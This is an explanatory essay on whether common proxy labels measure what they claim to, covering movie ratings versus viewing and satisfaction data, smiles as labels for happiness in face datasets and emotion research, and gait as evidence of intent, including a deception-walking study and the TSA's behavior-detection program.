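Even among people who have seen a movie, those who post a review may differ from the rest. Somebody who loved or hated it has more reason to write than somebody who thought it was fine. Consider an invented movie with 1,000 viewers:

| Stars the viewer would give | Viewers | Share who post a review | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 2 | 200 | 2% | 4 |
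| 3 | 400 | 1% | 4 |
| 4 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| 5 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

The viewers' average is 3.0 stars, but the 48 reviews average 3.5. Three stars was the most common opinion, held by 40% of viewers, but accounts for only 8% of the reviews. With the percentages that Marlin and colleagues estimated for songs, the same 1,000 people would produce about 50 ratings averaging 4.1.

Taking half a star off every movie wouldn't fix this. Suppose that, of another movie's viewers, 200 would give it two stars, 500 would give it three and 300 would give it four. Their average rating would be 3.1, slightly higher than the first movie's. At the posting rates in the table above, they write 24 reviews with an average of 3.46, compared with 3.54 for the first movie. The movie that people liked less on average gets the higher score because their opinions of it varied more.

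Real ratings often have two peaks. In *Can Online Reviews Reveal a Product's True Quality?* (2006), Hu, Pavlou and Zhang found this pattern in the ratings for 53% of the Amazon products they studied. The average score for those products described an opinion that few reviewers held. Two peaks could also mean that buyers really were divided, and a company would have to ask a random sample of buyers to find out. The IMDb dataset exaggerates the pattern because its makers removed middling ratings, which may already have been too few.

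Reviewers can usually also see others' opinions before giving their own. *Social Influence Bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) tested the effect of this in a randomized experiment on a news website where users voted on each other's comments. The researchers gave some new comments a single fake upvote, gave others a single fake downvote and left the rest alone. The fake upvote raised comments' final scores by 25% on average. Later voters largely cancelled out the fake downvotes.

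The experiment shows that agreement among a thousand voters can be partly due to the first vote. The effect may be weaker for movies, because a person who has just watched a two-hour movie probably has a firmer opinion of it than a reader has of a comment on a news site. Reweighting won't remove the effect, because the votes themselves have changed. A company that records the average score each person saw before rating could at least check whether their ratings follow it.

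### What people rate highly and what they watch

Even an accurate and complete record of how much everyone enjoyed every movie might not show what each person wants to watch tonight.

Todd Yellin, a Netflix vice president, told reporters that customers' five-star ratings didn't match what they watched. Customers might give five stars to a serious documentary and three to a silly comedy, but spend more of their evenings on silly comedies. In 2009 Netflix had paid a $1 million prize to a team that predicted these ratings 10% more accurately than its own system did. In 2017 it replaced the stars with a thumbs up or thumbs down, which Yellin said had attracted 200% more ratings in a test.

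Neither rating has to be dishonest. People can admire a documentary and still be too tired for one after work. The stars may describe quality as the viewer sees it, while Netflix wanted to know what to put at the top of the screen. Changing to thumbs gave Netflix more labels, but a thumbs up can also record admiration, and it doesn't distinguish a movie someone liked from one they loved. Netflix added a two-thumbs-up button in 2022. (Developers of chatbots also train them on thumbs-up ratings, which creates problems of its own.)

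Viewing records show what people watch, and they are far more plentiful than ratings. Economists call the preferences people report "stated preferences" and those implied by their choices "revealed preferences". But people's choices can be a poor guide to what they want if they often regret those choices.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of a platform that tries to make its users happy but can see only how much they use it. The users sometimes act on impulse, against their own preferences. In this model, people can have long sessions that they get very little out of. Some changes to the content increase both use and happiness, while others increase use but make people less happy. Use can also rise steadily until people suddenly quit. The platform can't tell from usage alone which is happening. The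 model doesn't show how common any of this is in real life.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) provides some direct evidence from Twitter. It compared the tweets chosen by the site's engagement-based ranking algorithm with the tweets people would have seen in chronological order. The algorithm showed more emotional tweets and more tweets that were hostile to the other political side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked for them.

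Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if the site ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. Users would see less angry and partisan content, but possibly more that agreed with their existing views. Their answers therefore have their own bias, and a company that wanted its users to be well informed might not want to rank by them either. The result about political tweets also may not apply to movies, which people usually choose one at a time.

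"What the person will want to watch next" can mean two things. The first is that the customer will play a movie if the service shows it on the home screen tonight. Viewing records are a nearly direct label for that, provided the service accounts for what it showed people. The second is that the customer will be glad they watched the movie if they do watch it. A rating is probably closer to that, since the customer gives it after thinking about the movie.

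### The case for ratings

Ratings cost almost nothing to collect, and people's past ratings predict their future ratings fairly well. The winning system in Netflix's contest had a typical error of about 0.86 stars on a five-star scale. A rating is the right target label if the model is only used to show messages like "you would probably give this four stars".

Ratings also give people some control over what a service infers about their taste. A viewer who falls asleep while a series plays for six episodes can correct the record with a thumbs down. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) argues that preferences users express directly, through controls and settings, are the most robust evidence of what they value in the long run. However, only a fraction of users adopt such controls, so the problem of customers who don't rate remains.

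### Checking predictions against satisfaction

The best way to choose between ratings and viewing records would be to ask people later whether they are glad they watched something. Several recent studies come close to this.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video recommender at the Chinese company Kuaishou that was trained on viewers' survey answers as well as their behavior. The app asked "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and viewers clicked on fewer than 2% of these questions, which gave less than one answer per 10,000 views. In a seven-day test on live users, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the service and 0.5% in another, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%. Watch time rose by about half a percent.

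Satisfaction and watch time improved together, which is encouraging. But the app surveyed only people who had watched for at least seven seconds or got halfway through, which excluded those who left immediately. It also asked during the video, and the final test used the same question as the training, so the study can't show how people felt about the videos afterwards.

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared three survey questions that followed a recommended video. They asked some people how likely they were to return to the platform for similar posts, others whether the video was worth their time, and others whether it matched their interests. Each question had at least 58,000 responses from 18 countries. People who skipped the video could also get a question, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's method.

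Without any survey answers, a model predicted with 78% accuracy whether someone would come back the next day. Adding answers to the question about returning raised this to 83%, while adding answers to either of the other two made no significant difference. This is good evidence that the question about returning predicts returning, but not that it measures enjoyment better, because the model was only tested on predicting returns. "Was this video worth your time?" sounds closer to enjoyment, and since it didn't significantly improve the prediction, the result suggests that being satisfied differs from coming back the next day. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) points out that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.

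Bakhshi and colleagues then trained a model to predict the answers, so that the platform could use the predictions for videos nobody had been asked about. They left out people who had answered "neither likely nor unlikely", because including them made the model less accurate. The IMDb dataset also leaves out neutral reviews. In both cases the remaining labels are easier to predict, but the model learns nothing about people with no strong opinion. In a 14-day live test, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. The researchers say their results don't establish any longer-term value for users.

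Other studies cover a longer period or measure satisfaction more directly, but don't do both. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes a Spotify system that predicts on how many of the next 60 days a listener will return to a podcast or album. This is a much better sign of lasting interest than a click, but it is still a measure of behavior, not satisfaction. *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (2025) ranked chat-based recommenders by several automatic measures and by how satisfied users said they were. The best measure, which rewards success in short conversations, had a rank correlation of 0.78 with satisfaction, so it put about 89% of the pairs of systems in the same order. The worst had a correlation of 0.32, or about 66% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone who used the wrong measure to choose between two systems could easily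 pick the less satisfying one.

A team building a research platform for news recommendations found little or no research that had followed users' experience over time, and no guidance on how long a change to a recommender takes to affect people or how long the effect lasts (*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, 2025). A movie service could start with a modest study of its own, picking viewings at random, including ones abandoned after ten minutes, and asking the viewers a month later whether they were glad they had started the movie. Even a few thousand answers would show whether star ratings or viewing records had predicted them better.

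## Smiles as a label for happiness

A movie rating comes from the person who watched the movie, but in most collections of labeled faces, the label "happy" is the opinion of someone else who looked at a picture. Suppose a company sells shops an exit camera and claims that customers the model labels happy feel happy as they leave, so the manager can tell which days went well. That claim depends on whether the people who labeled the pictures are usually right about how others feel, which most tests of emotion-recognition models don't check.

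### How "happy" gets into a dataset

*Challenges in Representation Learning* (Goodfellow, Erhan and colleagues, 2013) describes how FER-2013, one of the best-known face datasets, was made. Its makers searched Google for images using 184 emotion words, such as "blissful" and "enraged", combined with words for gender, age or ethnicity. They kept the first 1,000 results for each of nearly 600 searches and used software to find the faces. Human labelers then removed pictures whose label looked wrong. The final set has 35,887 small grayscale images, 8,989 of them labeled "happiness". A picture got that label because Google returned it for a word like "blissful" and a labeler did not reject it, but nobody asked the people in the pictures how they felt.

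Goodfellow estimated that people match these labels about 65% of the time. The winner of the contest for which the researchers built the dataset reached 71%, and *Facial Expression Recognition with Deep Learning* (2020) gives 75.2% as the best published result by then. Models thus became better than people at guessing the labels that the search engine and the labelers had produced, but this doesn't show that they read emotions better than people do.

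Goodfellow also photographed members of his laboratory acting out the seven expressions in the dataset, and people identified the expression correctly in 68% of the pictures. According to the contest report, these 1,500 pictures contain no label noise as such, though the acting may have been poor. The labels are accurate for the expressions people were trying to act, but not necessarily for what they felt.

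A larger dataset, which Mollahosseini, Hasani and Mahoor (2017) introduced in *AffectNet*, relied more on human judgment. The researchers ran 1,250 searches in six languages and hired 12 annotators, who labeled 450,000 of the resulting faces, with one annotator for each picture. They labeled 146,198 faces happy, far more than any other emotion. Many of these came from searches for something else:

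| Emotion in the search | Results labeled with that emotion | Results labeled "happy" |
|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 48.9% | 48.9% |
| Sadness | 15.7% | 27.2% |
| Anger | 12.2% | 29.5% |
| Fear | 4.0% | 28.6% |

Mollahosseini and colleagues think this is because people tend to publish pictures of themselves with positive expressions. If so, many of the people in the "happy" pictures were probably posing, and people smile for cameras in all sorts of moods.

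To measure agreement, the researchers had a second annotator independently label 36,000 of the pictures, which also became the test set. The two annotators chose the same category for 61% of them. Agreement was highest for "happy", at about 80%, so it is a fairly reliable label. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers used the label that matched the emotion in the original search. If neither matched, they picked one of the two at random. This happened for about 28% of the test pictures, so a model shouldn't be expected to match these labels perfectly.

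Mollahosseini and colleagues define affect as the outward expression of feelings, and they told annotators to choose the emotion that the face depicts. The labels suit that purpose reasonably well, but they become a problem when someone trains a model on them and sells it as a way to find out how customers feel.

Older datasets mostly used posed faces. One contains 213 pictures of ten Japanese women who posed seven expressions. Posing gives clean labels, but people who pose an emotion show what they think it looks like. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, actors responded to detailed scenarios, and their faces showed only three of 13 emotions with even moderate consistency. Happiness was one of the three, along with fear and surprise.

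### How often happy people smile

To test whether a smile shows happiness, researchers need to know something about how the person feels. In a typical experiment, they show participants a film or picture, ask how they feel, and record their faces. Trained coders then note each visible movement using the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers the movements. Movement 12 is the upward pull of the mouth corners in a smile, and movement 6 is the raising of the cheeks, which wrinkles the skin beside the eyes.

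Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, reviewed research on facial expressions of six emotions. They asked whether people usually make the expected face when they feel the emotion (reliability), whether they rarely make it otherwise (specificity), and whether both hold across people, situations and cultures (generalizability). Reliability here does not mean consistency across repeated measurements. They concluded that people smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but that the link is too weak and variable to justify inferring someone's emotional state from their face.

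The most thorough count is *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021), which combined the results of many studies on happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. On average, the complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion only 13% of the time. Counting partial expressions raised this to 23%. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated 0.30 with the intensity of the expression. The link was strongest for disgust and weakest for surprise.

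These averages don't show the difference between amusement and other kinds of happiness, such as joy and sensory pleasure, which matters a lot for smiles. *Coherence between Emotion and Facial Expression* (Reisenzein, Studtmann and Horstmann, 2013) reviewed laboratory experiments and separated the two. The correlations below are within-person, meaning they measure whether somebody smiles more at the things they find funnier, averaged over participants.

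| Feeling | How many people showed the expression | Within-person correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Amusement | 57% smiled at single jokes, 90% at an unexpected funny event | 0.56 to 0.73 |
| Other positive feelings | No figures | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Surprise | At most 8% showed the full expression | 0.46 |
| Disgust | Up to 37% of children showed part of it at bad smells | 0.04 to 0.35 |
| Anger | 4% of pupils whose opponent cheated | 0.19 |

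Smiling is therefore a decent measure of whether somebody finds something funny, but a poor measure of other positive feelings. The figures for those feelings come from people looking at pleasant pictures, hearing sounds, reading words or imagining happy scenes. A dataset that labels both amusement and these other feelings "happy" hides the difference. The shop's customers are more likely to be pleased with a new coat than amused by it, so the lower row of figures is the relevant one.

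### Smiles and company

Studies outside the laboratory suggest that people smile largely because others are there to see it. In 1979 the psychologists Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston reported that bowlers rarely smiled while they were still facing the pins, even after a good roll, but often smiled when they turned around to their friends. In 1995 José-Miguel Fernández-Dols and María-Angeles Ruiz-Belda reported a similar pattern among Olympic gold medallists. The winners smiled mostly while they were dealing with officials and the public, and much less while they waited or listened to the anthem, though they were presumably happy about the medal throughout.

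Presuming that winners are happy is a weakness, because success is only a proxy for happiness. Barrett and colleagues describe two studies of judo winners that instead asked the athletes how happy they were. In the first study, only 8 of 55 winners produced a smile that also involved the muscles around the eyes, all while interacting with someone. In the second, 25 of 119 winners smiled this way. Interacting with the audience predicted these smiles better than reported happiness did.

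*Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* recorded Dutch and Chinese children playing a game alone or in pairs. After a win, children in pairs smiled 31 times and children alone smiled 16 times. All of the difference came from the Chinese children, who smiled 19 times in pairs and 4 times alone. The Dutch children smiled 12 times in each situation. Altogether, the children smiled 47 times after wins and 45 times after losses. These are raw counts, and the groups may not have been the same size, but a model that used smiles as a label for happiness would have rated the losers about as happy as the winners.

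*Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which both a frustrating task and a delightful one made participants smile. According to Psyciencia, a Spanish-language psychology site, Fernández-Dols sees facial expressions such as smiles more as tools for social interaction than as displays of a basic emotion.

Smiles can still be evidence of happiness, since being with others may bring out smiles mainly in people who are already happy, or it may cheer people up. But without information about the situation, a model trained on pictures can't distinguish a customer who is smiling because they are pleased from one who has just said goodbye to the cashier.

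### The case for reading smiles

The view that faces show emotions goes back to Darwin, and its best-known modern defender is the psychologist Paul Ekman. He found that people in many Western and Eastern cultures chose the same emotion words for the same photographs of faces. These were onlookers' judgments, so they can't show what the people in the photographs felt. But if expressions carried no information, it would be odd for people in so many cultures to have learned to read them the same way.

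Researchers in Ekman's tradition also distinguish polite smiles from Duchenne smiles, named after the 19th-century French neurologist who described them. A Duchenne smile combines movements 12 and 6, so that the eyes wrinkle as the mouth turns up. Its defenders regard it as a spontaneous sign of real enjoyment, and some evidence supports them. *Are Clowns Good for Everyone?* studied patients during a visit from a hospital clown. Those who produced more Duchenne smiles found the visit funnier (a correlation of 0.57) and reported more positive feelings (0.46). Those who produced more smiles of other kinds enjoyed taking part less (−0.62). A camera that could distinguish the two kinds would apparently be much more useful than one that only detected smiles.

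The eye movement in a Duchenne smile doesn't always distinguish happy smiles from others. *No smile like another* examined a selection of smiles that people had produced in different moods. Among younger people, the eye movement appeared in 57% of the smiles that accompanied positive feelings and 57% of those that accompanied negative ones. Each group had only about 14 smiles, so the study could have missed a modest difference. Barrett and colleagues also cite research in which people deliberately produced Duchenne smiles when they weren't happy. The clown study may have succeeded because clowns cause amusement, the one feeling closely associated with smiles.

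Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023) reply more directly in *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*, accepting Durán and Fernández-Dols's averages but drawing the opposite conclusion. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the effects found in earlier meta-analyses in social and personality psychology. They also object that Durán and Fernández-Dols kept studies of amusement out of the main analysis of happiness and left out studies that follow the same person across several events. Including both would have made the link look stronger.

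The objection about within-person studies matters only to someone who can follow the same person over time, such as a tennis coach. *Examining the relation between emotional experiences and emotional expressions* found that after players won a point, the positive emotion they felt and the positive emotion they expressed had a within-player correlation of 0.58. A camera at a shop exit records most people only once, so its footage can't show how much each of them usually smiles.

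The two sides disagree more about how much a correlation of 0.30 matters than about the data. A link of that size across many studies is a real finding for a theory of emotion, and it would be wrong to call faces meaningless, but it is a weak basis for judging one person from one picture. *Faking It Isn't Making It*, a 2025 review, reports general agreement that smiles occur with happiness more often than chance would predict, but calls the relationship weak and variable.

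Defenders have also revised the theory. In Emotion Researcher's *Debate*, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro concede that some emotions have no distinct facial expression, and argue that researchers should also study voice, gaze, touch and movement. Keltner, Alan Cowen and others now propose that more than 20 emotions have characteristic patterns across several of these channels. On this view, studies of six emotions and fixed facial poses test an outdated version of the theory. The argument is partly convincing, but it also counts against products that infer happiness from a still picture of a face.

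In the largest study on this side, Cowen, Keltner and colleagues (2021) used machine learning to analyze 6 million videos from 144 countries. One model scored the faces for 16 kinds of expression, such as amusement and awe, and separate software identified the context, such as a wedding or a sporting competition. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular contexts, and these associations were about 70% the same across 12 regions of the world.

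The face model in that study learned from raters who looked at faces and chose words for them, and nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt. The context labels came from other sources, including the text attached to the videos, so the raters' ideas about faces can't easily explain the whole pattern. The study is therefore good evidence that people in many countries make similar-looking faces at similar events, but it can't show whether a smiling wedding guest is happy or just knows that guests should smile.

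A later study by many of the same researchers, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), compared people's facial expressions with the feelings they reported. It analyzed 45,231 recordings of people in North America, Europe and Japan reacting to videos, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished between feelings. These reports are better evidence than any number of onlookers' ratings because they came from the people who had the feelings. But even a clear pattern across all the recordings can leave a great deal of doubt about what the person in any one of them felt.

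### From a smile to a probability

Most of the studies above measure how often happy people smile, but the shop needs to know how often smiling people are happy. That also depends on how often unhappy people smile and how common happiness is. Barrett and colleagues note that most published studies don't report how often people make the expected face without feeling the emotion, so the numbers here are assumptions.

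Suppose that 40 of every 100 customers are happy, and that half of the happy customers and 20% of the others smile. Then 20 happy customers and 12 others smile. Seeing a smile therefore raises the probability that a customer is happy from 40% to 20 out of 32, or 62.5%.

The same calculation works for any setting if we use odds:

odds of happiness after seeing a smile = odds before × (share of happy people who smile ÷ share of others who smile)

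The odds of happiness before seeing the smile are 40 to 60, and the ratio is 50% ÷ 20% = 2.5. Multiplying them gives 100 to 60, or 62.5%. The smile affects the probability only through this ratio. The shop's cashiers are different because their employer requires them to smile. If half of the happy cashiers and half of the others are smiling at any moment, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40%.

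| Setting | Happy before we look | Smile if happy | Smile if not | Happy, given a smile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers at the exit | 40% | 50% | 20% | 62.5% |
| Cashiers who must smile | 40% | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Guests at a good party | 80% | 50% | 20% | 91% |
| People in a hospital waiting room | 10% | 50% | 20% | 22% |

The last two rows differ from the first only in the base rate. A company that tested its camera at parties would find that nearly everyone the camera labeled happy was happy, but the same camera would be wrong about most smiling people in the waiting room.

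The assumed numbers for customers do not understate the link between smiling and being happy. They imply a correlation of about 0.32, close to the average of 0.30 that Durán and Fernández-Dols found (although theirs concerns how strong the feeling and the expression are, not just whether they are present). If onlookers label every smiling customer happy and everyone else not happy, a model that matches their labels perfectly will be right about customers' feelings 68% of the time. Always answering "not happy" would be right 60% of the time.

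Comparing daily averages reduces the effect of errors about individuals, but less than the manager might hope. With these numbers, 32% of customers smile on an ordinary day, when 40% are happy, and 35% smile on a day when 50% are happy. With 1,000 customers on each day, chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size. And if more people come with friends on Saturdays, and this adds five percentage points to the smiling rate of happy and unhappy customers alike, 37% will smile and the manager would wrongly conclude that customers are happier on Saturdays.

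### Models tested on what people say they feel

*Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a shift toward large language models that combine facial expressions with words, voice and general knowledge about the world. Such a model might infer that a person smiling at a funeral is probably being polite. To find out whether it does better than a system that uses only faces, researchers have to compare its answers with how people say they feel.

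El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, did this for speech and text, though not for faces. They trained models on podcast clips that listeners had labeled, then tested them on two collections in which the speakers had also rated their own feelings. In one collection, MuSE, people spoke for about two minutes and then rated how positive and how excited they felt. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means none. The score works like a correlation but also drops when predictions are too high or too low overall.

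| Ratings of the MuSE recordings | Agreement with listeners | Agreement with the speakers themselves |
|---|---|---|
| How excited, from the voice | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| How positive, from the words | 0.62 to 0.64 | 0.31 to 0.32 |

A team that tested its voice model only against listeners' labels would have thought that it measured excitement fairly well, but the model's scores had almost no relation to how excited the speakers felt. A general-purpose language model with no training for the task reached 0.34 for positive feelings, which was not meaningfully better than the specialized models. The models were about as accurate as the listeners they imitated, whose labels agreed with the speakers at only 0.30 to 0.35 for positive feelings and not at all for excitement.

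In the other collection, IEMOCAP, actors rated their feelings after watching recordings of themselves. Listeners and speakers agreed much better, at 0.78 for positive feelings and 0.56 for excitement. The models' agreement was also much higher. El-Tawil and colleagues think the delay before the actors rated themselves is a likely reason. Someone watching a recording of their own performance is partly an onlooker, so high agreement with this kind of self-report is weaker evidence than it seems.

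The models did far better when people talked about something important to them. For the MuSE recordings that mattered most to the speaker, the language model's agreement on positive feelings was 0.8. For those that mattered least, agreement was near zero for all the models. This may be the most useful result for anyone planning a product, since a customer leaving a shop rarely feels strong emotion. But it needs confirmation, because the same language model rated how much each recording mattered, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its ratings, for obvious errors.

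Self-reports are also flawed. People can have a feeling without noticing it, and some find feelings hard to put into words. But Barrett and colleagues found no pattern of heart rate, sweating or brain activity that reliably identifies a particular emotion, so asking people is the best check available for now.

### Microsoft's withdrawal and the EU ban

In 2018, as Barrett and colleagues recount, Microsoft advertised software on its website that could detect emotions such as happiness and contempt from video of a face, and described the expressions as universal. In June 2022 the company announced that it would withdraw this feature from general use, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are.

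The European Union has since gone further with its AI Act, which bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education from biometric data, such as faces and voices. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Two days later, the European Commission approved non-binding guidelines on how to apply it, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (Marassi, 2025). The guidelines extend "the workplace" to recruitment and probation periods, HRD reports in *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

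The Act's preamble lists three main shortcomings of these systems, the same three that Barrett and colleagues identified in 2019: limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalizability. According to the preamble, software that only detects a smile isn't inferring an emotion, but using the smile to conclude that a person is happy is emotion recognition.

The ban has large gaps. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, a law firm's summary, lists uses that the guidelines leave outside it:

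- inferring emotions from written text, which isn't biometric data
- detecting pain or fatigue, for example in pilots
- tracking the emotions of a call center's customers
- medical and safety uses, even at work or in schools

These exceptions depend on who is being watched and why, not on how well the inference works. A smile is no better evidence of happiness in a customer than in a student, and a system with a medical purpose still needs a valid label.

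Under this rule, the shop may not use the camera to infer its cashiers' emotions, but the ban doesn't cover its customers (other laws, such as those on privacy, still apply). The company could also make the smaller claim that its camera counts smiles. Software agrees with expert coders on more than 90% of facial movements in good laboratory pictures, but on less than 83% in everyday ones. If the manager wants to know how customers feel, asking a random sample of them at the door would be better. Comparing a few hundred answers with the camera's labels would also show whether the camera was worth buying.

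## Gait as a sign of intent

An airport can't learn much by asking travelers whether they plan an attack, because anyone who does has a reason to lie, unlike most customers when a shop asks whether they are happy. Suppose a company instead sells airports a camera system that records the gait of everyone who walks through the terminal. The company claims that the system identifies those who intend to harm others, so that officers can search them. To support this claim, the company needs to show that gait carries information about intent, which it can't do without a label that records intent.

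### What a walk reveals

A person's walk carries a lot of information about their body. For *A Gait Foundation Model Predicts Multi-System Health Phenotypes from 3D Skeletal Motion* (2026), Gabet, Kohn and colleagues used a single depth camera to record 3,414 adults in Israel doing five tasks, such as walking on a treadmill and standing up from a chair. Predictions from these recordings correlated about 0.7 with age, 0.9 with body mass index and 0.8 with fat around the internal organs, and they distinguished men from women almost perfectly. Each person's pattern stayed stable across repeat visits, which helps explain why gait can also identify people.

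We can trust these results because the labels don't depend on how the person walks. Researchers calculate age from a birth date and body mass index from height and weight, and when they record someone twice, they know it is the same person. Age and weight alone predict many illnesses, so Gabet and colleagues also tested whether adding gait improved predictions based on age, height, body mass index and organ fat. It did for all 18 groups of health measures in men and 17 of them in women, though some gains were modest.

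The label is less independent of gait when the illness is depression. In *A Non-Invasive 3D Gait Analysis Framework for Quantifying Psychomotor Retardation* (2026), a model explained 64% of the variation in depression severity using nine measurements of movement, such as how often the arms swing. But common rating scales for depression count slowed movement as a symptom, so part of any link between gait and severity may come from how severity is scored.

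Labels for the emotion in a person's walk usually come from onlookers, so they have the same weakness as most labels for pictures of faces. They might still be enough for an animator.

### Possible labels for intent

Nobody can observe an intention, so a dataset has to record a proxy. The main candidates are a confession, a later act, an instruction to an actor, and an annotator's guess.

A confession comes from the one person who knows what they intended, but usually only after they have been caught. People who escaped or changed their minds rarely confess, and some confessions are false. Even an honest person may not remember whether they had already made up their mind when the camera filmed them an hour before the act.

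What someone did later is easier to verify than what they intended, but the two can differ. A man who enters the terminal planning an attack may lose his nerve, while another arrives peacefully and starts a fight over a canceled flight. If security officers stop the first man at the door, there will be no attack to record, even though he planned one. Attacks are also so rare that an airport could never collect enough examples to train a model.

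Researchers can instruct as many actors as they like, and they know what they told each one to do. But, as with posed faces, the acted walk shows only how the actor thinks an attacker walks.

Annotators' guesses about intent are the cheapest labels to collect but also the worst, because annotators have no information beyond the model's input. Age and sex are also so easy to tell from a walk that a model trained on guesses from annotators who are suspicious of young men could simply learn to flag young men.

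### The Liar's Walk

In *The Liar's Walk*, Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) gave people an instruction but also something real to hide. They recruited 162 people on a university campus, with an average age of about 20, and randomly assigned each to a "natural" or a "deceptive" condition. Participants in both conditions walked through a lobby to a chair, picked up an object, exchanged it for a package from a person in a hoodie, left the package on the chair and walked back.

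In the natural condition, the object was a collection of computer science papers on top of the chair. In the deceptive condition, it was a big roll of money under the chair, and the person in the hoodie had the hood up and wore sunglasses. The experimenter also stressed that the package was a secret and that nobody in the lobby should notice anything.

Cameras recorded four walks for each participant. Software converted the recordings into moving stick figures with 16 joints, which removed clothing and carried objects from view. After discarding recordings with large errors, the researchers had 556 walks. They expanded these to 2,224 examples by mirroring them and shifting their timing, and labeled each example with the participant's condition. Their best model combined the stick figures with measurements such as stride length and with gestures the researchers noted by hand. It matched the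 label for 88.41% of the test examples, whereas always answering "deceptive" would have been right about 55% of the time.

The researchers picked the test examples at random from the expanded set, so the model may have trained on mirrored copies of walks in the test. But when they tested it on people who weren't in the training data, accuracy fell only to 85.06%, which suggests that mirrored copies and repeated people explain little of the result. Assigning students to the two groups at random also makes this study much stronger than Wu and Zhang's work on criminals' faces, because both groups came from the same pool of students and crossed the same lobby.

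The model therefore probably learned a real difference between the two conditions. We can't tell which difference, because the conditions varied in the object, its position, the stranger's appearance and the instructions. Someone carrying papers may swing their arms differently from someone carrying a roll of money, and a stick figure would still show that. The deceptive group also looked around and put their hands in their pockets more often.

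The reported accuracy combines all four walks. Accuracy on the first walk alone would be more informative, because nobody had picked anything up yet. Two negative control groups would also help. One could carry the money without being asked to hide it, and the other could carry the papers after hearing that people in the lobby would be judging their posture. If the model classified the second group as deceptive, it would be detecting self-consciousness.

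Even a model that passed these checks would not have learned to recognize hostile intent. The participants knew they were in an experiment and were doing what the experimenter had asked. Their intent was closer to that of a man hiding an engagement ring than to an attacker's. A practiced smuggler, meanwhile, may have learned to walk normally. Randhavane and colleagues call their results preliminary, point out that the stakes were low, and advise using other evidence before making a final decision to label a walk "deceptive". The study supports the claim that students who are asked to hide something walk differently, on average, from students who aren't.

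### Intentions that someone can check within seconds

Some intentions are much easier to study. A self-driving car has to predict whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road, and a few seconds later its cameras will have recorded whether the pedestrian did. Some datasets, such as PIE, have a separate label for whether onlookers thought the pedestrian wanted to cross. The two labels can differ, for example when someone wants to cross but waits for a truck to pass. Avoiding a collision requires predicting whether the pedestrian will cross, but the onlookers' label may be more useful for deciding whether to stop and let someone go first.

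*Analyzing Gait Adaptation with Hemiplegia Simulation Suits and Digital Twins* (2025) describes a similar model for a rollator (a wheeled walking frame) that could warn its user about obstacles. The model used motion sensors to predict "turning" or "walking straight". It was right 93.5% of the time on new rounds by the person whose data it was trained on, but only 75% of the time on other people. Retraining it with a tenth of a new person's data raised this to 86%.

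The study calls this detecting the intention to turn, but the label records the turn itself. The most useful signals came from gyroscopes, which measure rotation, so the model may only be detecting that a turn has started. That could still be useful if the warning comes early enough, which the developers could measure. The drop to 75% is more worrying for the airport company, whose cameras would record most travelers for the first time.

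### Behavior detection at airports

The United States has tried to detect hostile intent from behavior on a large scale, using people instead of cameras. In 2007 the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began deploying officers who watched passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. An officer assessed the average passenger in less than 30 seconds, giving points for each sign. Passengers with enough points went through a search and a casual conversation, and officers called the police if their suspicions grew. By 2012 the program had about 3,000 officers at 176 airports and had cost about $900 million. These figures come from *Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews federal programs for Congress.

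At 49 airports over two years, the officers selected about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365, or 0.6% of those selected. The recorded reasons for arrest were false documents, immigration status, outstanding warrants, drugs, undeclared currency and "other". The program was supposed to find people who threatened aviation, not just anyone with something to hide, such as drugs. GAO cites a warning from a 2008 study for the Department of Defense that finding smugglers or people with warrants doesn't show that a method can find terrorists.

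The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which runs the TSA, used a similar label when it tested the program in 2011. It counted passengers as high-risk if they had a fraudulent document or a serious prohibited item, or if the police arrested them. According to the department's study, 14 of 41 behavioral signs were more common among high-risk passengers. GAO repeated the analysis with all 247,630 referrals and found 18 signs that were associated with at least one high-risk outcome and 20 that were more common among passengers who were not high-risk.

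Those 20 signs may not be misleading among travelers in general. GAO considered the data too unreliable to settle the question, and the data covered only passengers who had already been selected. A passenger without a particular sign needed points from other signs to be selected. As with the contest winners at Google, this kind of selection can produce a negative correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population.

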